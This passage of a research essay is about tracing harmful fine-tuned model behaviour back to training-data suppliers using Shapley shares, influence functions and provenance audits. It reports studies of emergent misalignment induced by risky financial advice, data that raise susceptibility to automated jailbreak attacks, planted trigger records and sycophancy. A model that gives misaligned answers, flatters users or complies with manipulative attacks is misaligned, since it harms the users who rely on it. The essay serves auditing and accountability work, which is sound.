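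One apparent success seems to have come from a bad training run. After Rosser and Lee removed documents chosen by a probe, the model referred to ethical theories much less often, but it had also failed to pick up the other behaviours. A retraining test that measured only the target behaviour would have missed this.

Rosser and Lee also trained models on only part of the data. A model trained only on coding problems still leaned left and presented both sides of issues. Removing every bold marker from the training documents did not reduce how often the model used bold text. Refusal, by contrast, did not increase after training on coding problems, but it returned when they added the documents that the judge or the probe had linked to it.

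They suggest that the behaviours may come from weak signals spread across all the documents. Alternatively, the model may already have learned them as parts of an assistant's character, so that almost any examples of an assistant at work bring them out together. They lean towards the second explanation for OLMo 3 because its earlier training included instructions and worked reasoning. For some behaviours, starting the model's reasoning with "Okay" was enough to close the whole gap between the versions before and after fine-tuning. Removing documents worked somewhat better when they began from a still earlier version, without that earlier training.

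Under the second explanation, Shapley shares would be correct but of little use. If any supplier's data could bring out the behaviour, a supplier of coding problems would receive as much blame for political bias as a supplier of political conversations. The data that originally taught the behaviour would receive no blame, because the developer used them before any supplier joined.

### Harmful data that look harmless

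Rosser and Lee checked that their methods could work when the cause was known. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, which produced emergent misalignment, and had each method choose 6,000 records to remove:

| How they chose the 6,000 records | Financial records removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
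| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Comparison of activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| Known source of each record | 6,000 | 0.00% |

The judge left 163 financial records in the data, which were not enough to misalign the model. That fits the threshold between 1% and 5% that Paulo and colleagues found with career advice. The influence functions removed more of the financial records than the comparison of activations did, but left about twice as much misalignment, apparently because they missed many of the records with the most effect.

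Paulo and colleagues had better results with influence functions in a similar test. In an equal mixture of good and bad career advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, better than influence functions did. But removing the most influential fifth of the examples reduced misalignment slightly more than removing the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful. This may be because Paulo and colleagues calculated influence by contrasting aligned and misaligned answers to the same question, which cancels out features the answers share.

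Small differences in an attribution method's design can greatly affect whether it finds harmful training data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, hid a small set of harmful examples in a large instruction dataset and fine-tuned three language models on the mixture. For Llama 2 7B, the harmful share of each method's ten highest-ranked examples averaged about 0% for ordinary influence functions, 90% for a gradient method called LESS, and more than 99% for their own method, which compares internal representations and their gradients. All the methods ranked the same examples for the same model. The test measures only whether a method finds the harmful examples, not which of them mattered most.

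A judge has an advantage when harmful data look harmful, as risky financial advice does. Reddy and colleagues studied data that look harmless but still make a model easier to manipulate. They scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, by how closely their gradients matched those of 43,469 unsafe answers. They removed the highest-scoring fifth, trained three small models, and measured how often an automated attack could make each one comply with harmful requests:

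| Model | Full dataset | A fifth removed by a model judge | A fifth removed by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The judge made almost no difference, while the gradient method helped every model. The gradients all came from one Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, so one model's scores can be useful for others even if the models would rank individual records differently.

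The gradient method more often removed examples containing failed attempts to run code, simple programming tasks and arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive and do not claim that such examples cause the harm. If they do, a supplier of ordinary maths problems could deserve some of the blame, though nobody reading its data would expect it.

### Repeating the attribution

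An attribution can also change even when the data and method stay the same. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested this in reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own answers and learns from the rewards they receive. After a short warm-up on ten examples, a small Qwen model received extra reward for some early answers in which it responded to one nonsense word with another, so the cause of the behaviour was known. Nautiyal deliberately chose a concentrated cause, and cites Blank and colleagues' finding that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, is so widely spread over preference data that filtering it out would remove much of the dataset.

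In an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, removing the rewarded answers and retraining reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points with three different seeds. Removing the same number of random answers had no effect.

Gradient methods mostly identified the training steps in which the model learned something, but did not distinguish the answers that had taught it the behaviour from the others in those steps. About 40% of the answers they selected were the rewarded ones, compared with 9% by chance. Ranking training steps by gradient size alone, without any information about the behaviour, did about as well.

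Nautiyal therefore also scored newly generated answers one by one and corrected for fluency, because fluency alone could predict which answers showed the behaviour. The measure was how often an answer with the behaviour scored higher than one without it. The results for the three seeds were 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629, where 0.5 is chance. The second result, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.548 to 0.700, did not replicate when Nautiyal generated new answers from the same saved model. The new result was 0.526, with an interval that included 0.5.

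The interval covered only the uncertainty within one set of answers. Training also varied, and the three final models, trained with identical settings, showed the behaviour on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. These results come from one small model and one artificial behaviour, but an auditor who relied on a single training or scoring run could have reached the opposite conclusion by chance.

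### Adding up scores by provenance

Scores for groups of records might be more stable than scores for individual records. If two records are nearly interchangeable, their order may change between runs while their combined score stays about the same.

Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with a model that makes predictions from tables (*From Behavior to Provenance*). They trained it on 5,000 artificial tasks and recorded how a program had generated each one, for example whether it had missing values or a misleading shortcut. They measured prediction quality, so the results are not evidence about harm. When they used influence functions to rank the training data, the average correlation between rankings from different runs was 0.85 for individual tasks and 0.91 for the generating mechanisms. With three other methods, the correlation was also higher for mechanisms, by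 0.02 to 0.06.

Adding up scores by supplier may not bring the same improvement. Tasks from the same mechanism resemble one another, so interchangeable tasks usually fall into the same group and can swap scores without changing its total. But two suppliers may hold copies or paraphrases of the same documents. Scores could then move from one supplier to the other between runs, and adding up each supplier's scores would not make the ranking more stable.

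For a behaviour involving misleading shortcuts, Bouadi and colleagues also checked how many of each method's highest-ranked tasks contained a shortcut, and how much removing the highest-ranked shortcut tasks affected the model. The gradient method TracIn was better at finding shortcut tasks, which were 1.81 times as common at the top of its ranking as in the whole dataset, compared with 1.60 times for influence functions. But removing the shortcut tasks that influence functions ranked highest affected the model more. The effect was 0.030 larger than that of removing random shortcut tasks, compared with 0.023 larger for TracIn. Similarly, in Rosser and Lee's control test for harmful behaviour, the method that found more of the financial records reduced misalignment less.

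### Disagreement between methods

Schoenegger and Roth (November 2026) compared 12 methods directly in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. The methods fall into four families that score records by gradients, by the model's internal states, by a separate model's summary of their meaning, or by the words they share with the test case. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven language models on five datasets covering general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and tracing facts. None of the tests concerned harmful behaviour.

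Methods from the same family often agreed about which of two records mattered more, although their rankings of the full data agreed only moderately. Methods from different families agreed little. Schoenegger and Roth used one method's scores to predict which of two records another method would rank higher, a test on which guessing would be right half the time. The predictions were consistently right more than 75% of the time only within a family. Between families, they exceeded 65% only when one method compared words and the other compared meanings. The pattern was much the same in all seven models.

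Kowal and colleagues found a similar division in their data on emergent misalignment. Methods that used the same trait direction tended to agree more with one another than with ordinary influence functions, even when one used gradients and the other did not.

We can expect some disagreement between the methods because they measure different things. A record that resembles a harmful answer may not have led the model to produce it, and the records that did may look quite different. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that combining several types of method could give a fuller account of which data mattered. They also warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports a claim they already want to make, even after other methods have failed to support it.

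## What can an audit conclude from an attribution that might reverse?

If a harmful record listed under supplier A turns out to have come from supplier B, the blame for it should move to B. In the four-record example, A has 2/3 of the blame under the original register and B has 2/3 under the corrected one. Each result is right if its register is right, so the reversal does not mean the calculation has failed.

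If the auditor cannot establish which register is correct, it would be a mistake to name A as the main source of the harm. She can still conclude that, if A supplied both of the trigger records listed under its name, it has the largest share. She may only need to check two entries to find out whether it did.

Reversals with other causes need different responses. If the order of two suppliers changes with the random seed, the auditor has trained too few models, and training more should settle the order. If the order changes when she counts two subsidiaries as one company, or gives dangerous legal advice more weight than medical advice, more computing won't help because she has asked two different questions. She must either justify choosing one question or report both answers.

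A less specific finding may also hold when the full ranking doesn't. Suppose A has 30 points of the blame, B has 28 and C has 2. A few register errors might swap A and B, but it could take hundreds to bring C level with either. The auditor could then report that A's and B's data account for nearly all the harm, without saying which contributed more.

### Shares or leads?

The best argument for Shapley shares is that they make an auditor's judgements explicit. Without a formal rule, she would still have to decide how to treat suppliers whose data are redundant or harmful only in combination, and others might be unable to check how she decided. The axioms settle these questions before anyone knows the results. The shares also sum to the harm that fine-tuning added, so a court could use them to divide a bill. A supplier who objects can dispute the register, the utility function or a particular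 axiom.

Work on moral responsibility provides further support. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern describe a lake with 100 fishermen, where all the fish will die if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so his own choice seems to make almost no difference. Judged individually, every fisherman is nearly blameless, although the group is clearly to blame. Leave-one-out has the same flaw when training data are redundant. Friedenberg and Halpern instead measure the blameworthiness of each subgroup and use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame among its members.

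Sceptics would use attribution only to find leads. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, take roughly this approach. They wrote 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles with the help of language models, trained nine open models on them, and asked each model questions about them. They tried to identify the articles that supported each answer. Their best method placed a correct source among its first ten suggestions 52.2% of the time on average, compared with 37.3% for the best text search. They aim to give an auditor a short list of documents to inspect, and they treat the causal effect of training data as a separate question.

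A reversal hardly matters when an investigator is looking for leads. If A and B swap first and second place, she will probably read both suppliers' documents anyway, and a false lead wastes her time without damaging a supplier's reputation. But the list in *DataDignity* contained no correct source almost half the time, so a supplier's absence from such a list does not clear that supplier. Leads are also not enough for an auditor who has to divide a bill among suppliers. She needs to calculate each supplier's share and show how easily the shares could change.

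### Contribution and culpability

Even a secure Shapley share measures only contribution. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, make blame depend on what a person believed before acting and what it would have cost to act differently. If someone did *a* but could have done *a′*, the degree of blameworthiness for a bad outcome, relative to *a′*, is

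$$\delta\cdot\frac{N-\max\big(c(a')-c(a),\,0\big)}{N}$$

Here δ is how much more likely the person thought the outcome was after *a* than after *a′*, or zero if it was no more likely. The function c gives the cost of each action. N is a number larger than any of these costs, and the larger it is, the less cost reduces the blame. If the person had several alternatives, the one that gives the highest result counts.

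Suppose a supplier sent medical conversations to a developer without checking them. It believed this gave a 35% chance of a model that offers dangerous advice, compared with 5% if it had checked them, so δ is 0.30. If checking would have cost 2 more units and N is 10, the supplier's blameworthiness is 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24. If it had good reason to think checking would lower the risk by only 1 percentage point, its blameworthiness would be 0.008. The records and the supplier's Shapley share are the same in both cases.

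The formula can also use beliefs that the person should have had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who honestly thinks a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings about patients with heart conditions. They would judge him by the probability he would have assigned had he read the warnings. A supplier that never looked at a sample of its own data could be judged similarly.

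They treat intention separately. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if they would not have taken the action had it been unable to affect that outcome. By this test, a supplier who planted trigger records intended the harm, but one who unknowingly copied the same records from the web did not.

A utility function that measures the rate of dangerous answers contains no information about beliefs or costs. Friedenberg and Halpern include both in the group's blameworthiness before they divide it. If the fishermen had no common language and could not have coordinated, the group would have little blame to share. Friedenberg and Halpern also require that a group never be less blameworthy than any of its subgroups, since the group could have done anything the subgroup could. A rate of harm does not meet this requirement, because adding protective data can lower the rate.

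The usual calculation also ignores the developer, who chose the data, decided whether to filter them and released the model. Since only suppliers are participants, efficiency means that they share all of the added harm and the developer gets none. An auditor could add the developer as a participant and assign zero utility to every coalition without it. In the four-record example, A and the developer would then get 5/12 each, and B and C would get 1/12 each. But the company that supplied the electricity for training would also get 5/12 if it took the developer's place in the calculation. The share reflects that training required the participant, whether or not it did anything wrong.

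Legal liability may depend little on a dataset's contribution to a model's behaviour, as a recent copyright case shows. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library. It circulated under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, although the books' rights holders had not given that permission. In the US case *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court accepted training on the books as fair use but did not extend this to obtaining and storing pirated copies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The court's distinction depended on how the company had obtained the books, which a Shapley share does not measure.

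Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026) make a similar distinction for credit in *ANML*. They say Shapley values identify whose data mattered to a model, while their own method identifies who contributed good data, using outside evidence such as the contributor's track record and whether anyone has verified the data. An auditor could use such evidence to decide whom to question about negligence, but *ANML*'s reputation scores would be a poor basis for blame. The paper suggests scores of 0.30 to 0.50 for new contributors and 0.70 to 0.90 for established ones with good records, so newcomers would look suspect even if they had done nothing wrong.

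### How accurate are provenance records?

The survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) distinguishes attribution that preserves provenance from attribution that infers it. A system that answers from a retrieved document can preserve the link between the answer and the document. A Shapley audit has to infer the effect of each supplier's data, but it also needs preserved records of who supplied which data.

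Most large audits of these records have looked at licences. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced 1,858 text datasets used for fine-tuning. On the three websites they checked, 69% to 72% of the datasets had no specified licence. The websites' licence categories matched the audit's findings only 35% to 54% of the time. One common cause seems to be that people mistake the licence on a project's code for the licence on its data.

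A dataset can have the wrong licence and still list the right supplier, so an auditor cannot use these figures as error rates for a supplier register. But the audit also found that the original sources are often lost or obscured as people repeatedly combine and repackage datasets. The organisations that release datasets often only collected text that others wrote.

Copyright notices are closer to a supplier register because they name the rights holder. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced these notices from datasets to models to applications. Even when a dataset came with a full licence and a copyright notice, only about 28% of the models trained on it kept the notice. When a model came with both, only about 6% of the applications that used it kept the model's notice.

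For individual records, the most useful measurement comes from computer code. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) studied The Stack v2, a training dataset of 583 million distinct files, each listed with a source repository. They compared these sources with an archive of nearly all public open-source projects. For 60.9 million files (10.4%), the listed repository was not where the file first appeared. In a smaller version of the dataset with near-duplicates removed, the figure was 7.0%.

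Whether these are errors depends on what the auditor means by a supplier. The listed source may be correct if the supplier is the repository from which the dataset's creators took the file, but about one entry in ten is wrong if it is the project that first published the file. Even the origin found in the archive could be wrong if the code first appeared outside public repositories. The distinction matters legally because the two repositories had different licence information in 37% of the mismatched cases.

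Records can be much better if a developer keeps them from the start. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) describes a corpus of 934 documents that language models wrote from scientific papers. The corpus records which model wrote each document and when, along with the source paper's identifier, web address and licence. The software will not build the corpus if any document lacks a real source paper. Even so, one of the three planned sources contributed no documents because the program could not read it, and nobody noticed until a separate check on the mix of sources. Accurate records for every document therefore do not guarantee that the dataset contains what its creators intended.

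### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. Providers must name large public datasets and list the web domains that supplied the most content, normally the top 10%. For data licensed commercially from rights holders, they need only state that they have licensing agreements and what types of content these cover. They might therefore not have to name a company that licensed harmful data to them.

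California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the datasets they used, including for fine-tuning. Developers must list the datasets' sources or owners, state whether they bought or licensed the data, and give the number of data points, though a general range is enough.

Neither law requires a developer to publish who supplied each record, so neither would support record-level attribution. The summaries could help an auditor list possible suppliers or notice one missing from the developer's register, but not decide whether a particular document came from A or B.

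### What the auditor should report

A defensible report gives enough detail for a reader to see what the ranking depends on. The entries below come from an invented audit of a fine-tuned model:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Participants | Four suppliers named in the developer's contracts, with two accounts under common ownership counted as one supplier |
| Utility | Percentage of dangerous answers to 1,600 medical questions, as rated by a model judge and checked by doctors on a sample |
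| Gap | 9 points for A and 5 for B, a gap of 4 points (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 5.6), from ten training runs per coalition |
| Smallest reversing set found | 31 of A's 2,000 records; moving them to B gives a gap of −2.5 points (−4.1 to −0.9) in new training runs |
| Number of errors that cannot reverse the order | Unknown, because nobody has established a limit on one record's effect |
| Other groupings and seeds | A still leads if B and C count as one company, and in nine of the ten sets of runs |
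| Retraining test | Removing A's data lowers the rate from 20% to 12%; removing as many random records lowers it to 19% |

If the register is broadly correct, the auditor could conclude from these results that A's data contributed more than B's to dangerous answers on these questions. She could not call the ranking secure, because errors in 1.6% of A's entries could reverse it. She would then check where those 31 records came from.

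The auditor should choose the participants and the utility before she sees any values, since she could otherwise pick the combination that favours a particular supplier. If she replaces retraining with attribution scores that take less compute, she should report results from at least two different types of method. Schoenegger and Roth found that agreement between types also varied with the task, so two methods that agree on general instructions may disagree about a harmful behaviour.

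Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, provide a useful template for the retraining test. To study how language models learn grammar and facts, they gathered every training example they could find of a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then trained one model with those examples and another without them, starting from the same initial parameters. They counted a test case as learned from the removed examples only if the first model preferred the correct sentence to every incorrect alternative and the second did not. After this test, they checked whether influence functions could find the examples.

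Before relying on her attribution method for a disputed behaviour, an auditor could test it by following the same order with a behaviour whose source she knows. Sindlinger and colleagues found that high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact in question. A high score is therefore not proof that a record contains anything visibly harmful.

If a harmful behaviour persists after A's data is removed, A's data may still have contributed to it. In earlier work, models learned an unusual English construction, as in "a beautiful five days", even after researchers had removed every example of it from the training data. The models had apparently learned it from related constructions.

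### Why a large reversing set proves little

To prove that a ranking is fragile, an auditor needs only one small set of records that reverses it, and it doesn't matter how she finds that set. If she moves 31 records from A to B, retrains the affected coalitions and finds B clearly ahead, she has shown that 31 errors are enough to reverse the ranking.

To prove that the ranking is robust, an auditor would have to rule out every smaller set. With 2,000 records, there are about two million possible pairs and more than a billion sets of three. If a greedy search finds a reversing set of 400 records, the smallest such set has at most 400 records but could have only two. A claim of robustness needs a lower bound, such as the guarantee from the gap formula, or an exact search of all sets up to a certain size.

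Si and Pei prefer overestimating the smallest set to underestimating it, because someone buying data to overtake a competitor would rather buy slightly too much than too little. For an auditor, overestimates are more dangerous because they make a ranking look harder to reverse than it is. If she runs the search several times, she should report the smallest confirmed set, not the average size.

An auditor should confirm each set of records with new training runs, because a search tends to select records whose effects it has overestimated. Si and Pei found reversals harder to confirm when one supplier had much more data than the other, and suggest that estimation errors may build up as more records move.

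With both a lower bound and a confirmed set, the auditor can give a range for the size of the smallest reversing set. If the guarantee covers four transfers and the search finds a reversing set of 31, the smallest one has between 5 and 31 records. The order is safe if the register contains at most four errors, but if it contains ten, she cannot tell whether the order is safe.

Checking provenance can narrow the uncertainty. Once the auditor has confirmed the origin of the 31 records, she can exclude them and search the rest for the smallest set that could reverse the attribution. This set cannot be smaller than the previous one, because she has only removed possibilities. It may be the same size, though, so she may have to repeat the process several times.

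### Two rankings with 2% of the entries wrong

In both earlier examples of the guarantee, A's Shapley value is 0.60 and B's is 0.20, but in the second, A's lead depends on one strong record. Suppose each entry in the register has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, and every error confuses A with B.

Correcting the errors would reduce the average gap from 0.40 to 0.384 in both examples, but the risk of a reversal is very different:

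| | 60 equal records against 20 | One strong record and 35 weak ones against 20 weak ones |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors that could reverse the order | 21 | 1 |
| Chance of a reversal with 2% random errors | Less than one in a billion billion | About 2% |
| Chance of a reversal with 10.4% random errors | Less than one in a million | About 10% |
| Deliberate misassignment of up to 2% of all records | Cannot reverse the order | Can reverse the order |

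With equal records, 2% of the register is fewer than two entries, so even deliberate misassignment would fall far short of the 21 needed. In the second example, 2% of the 56 entries allows one false entry. If B supplied the strong record and got the register to credit it to A, the auditor would rank A first when B should be first. Random errors would affect that entry only one time in 50, but someone trying to hide the source of the harm would target that one.

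The 2% rate is assumed and is much lower than the 10.4% mismatch in The Stack v2. Even at 10.4%, the first ranking would still be secure if errors were independent.

Whether errors occur together can matter more than how often they occur. Suppose A's 60 equal records arrived in two files of 30 and B's 20 arrived in one, and each file has a 2% chance of being listed under the wrong supplier. The expected share of wrong entries is still 2%, but the chance of a reversal rises to about 4%, because one misattributed file from A usually puts B ahead. To judge how secure a ranking is, an auditor needs to know the overall error rate, how the developer assigned records to suppliers, and whether any supplier could have interfered.

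### Cost and access to data

Repeating the calculation for possible register errors could require too much compute for language models. Moving a record from supplier A to supplier B affects only the coalitions that contain exactly one of the two, which is eight of the 16 coalitions when there are four suppliers. Based on Song and colleagues' estimate of the compute needed to train a nine-billion-parameter model, retraining on these eight would take about 100 GPU-hours per seed, and testing 200 records one at a time would take about 20,000.

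The auditor can look for a small set of data that might reverse the ranking without retraining, by using influence functions, a model judge or her own reading of the data. She can then retrain the eight coalitions to test the set she chooses, which would take about 1,000 GPU-hours with ten seeds. If her search method is poor, she may miss a small reversing set, but she won't wrongly call a secure ranking fragile, provided the new runs are precise enough. For pretraining, even one such test would usually take too much compute, so attribution scores for pretraining data should be treated only as leads.

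Access to the data is a harder problem. According to *Don't Trust the Label*, only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, declare their training datasets. An outside auditor may have neither the records nor the register. The developer could run the calculations for her, but it has an interest in the result. She could make manipulation harder by fixing the participants, the measure of harm and the seeds in advance, and by keeping the test questions secret until the developer has handed over the trained models.

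Suppliers could help check the register without showing the auditor their data. A supplier could give her digests, short codes calculated from the contents of each record it had sent, and she could compare them with digests from the developer. Jahanshahi and Mockus traced files by their digests and could link all but about 2.5% of a large sample to the archive's history. Changing a single character changes the digest, so the comparison would miss records that the developer had edited or reformatted. A supplier could also leave out the digests of harmful records, unless it had deposited a complete list with a third party when it delivered the data.

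If the developer refuses to share its records or retrain the model, an auditor can still test the finished model and document the harm it does, but she cannot calculate the suppliers' Shapley shares of that harm.
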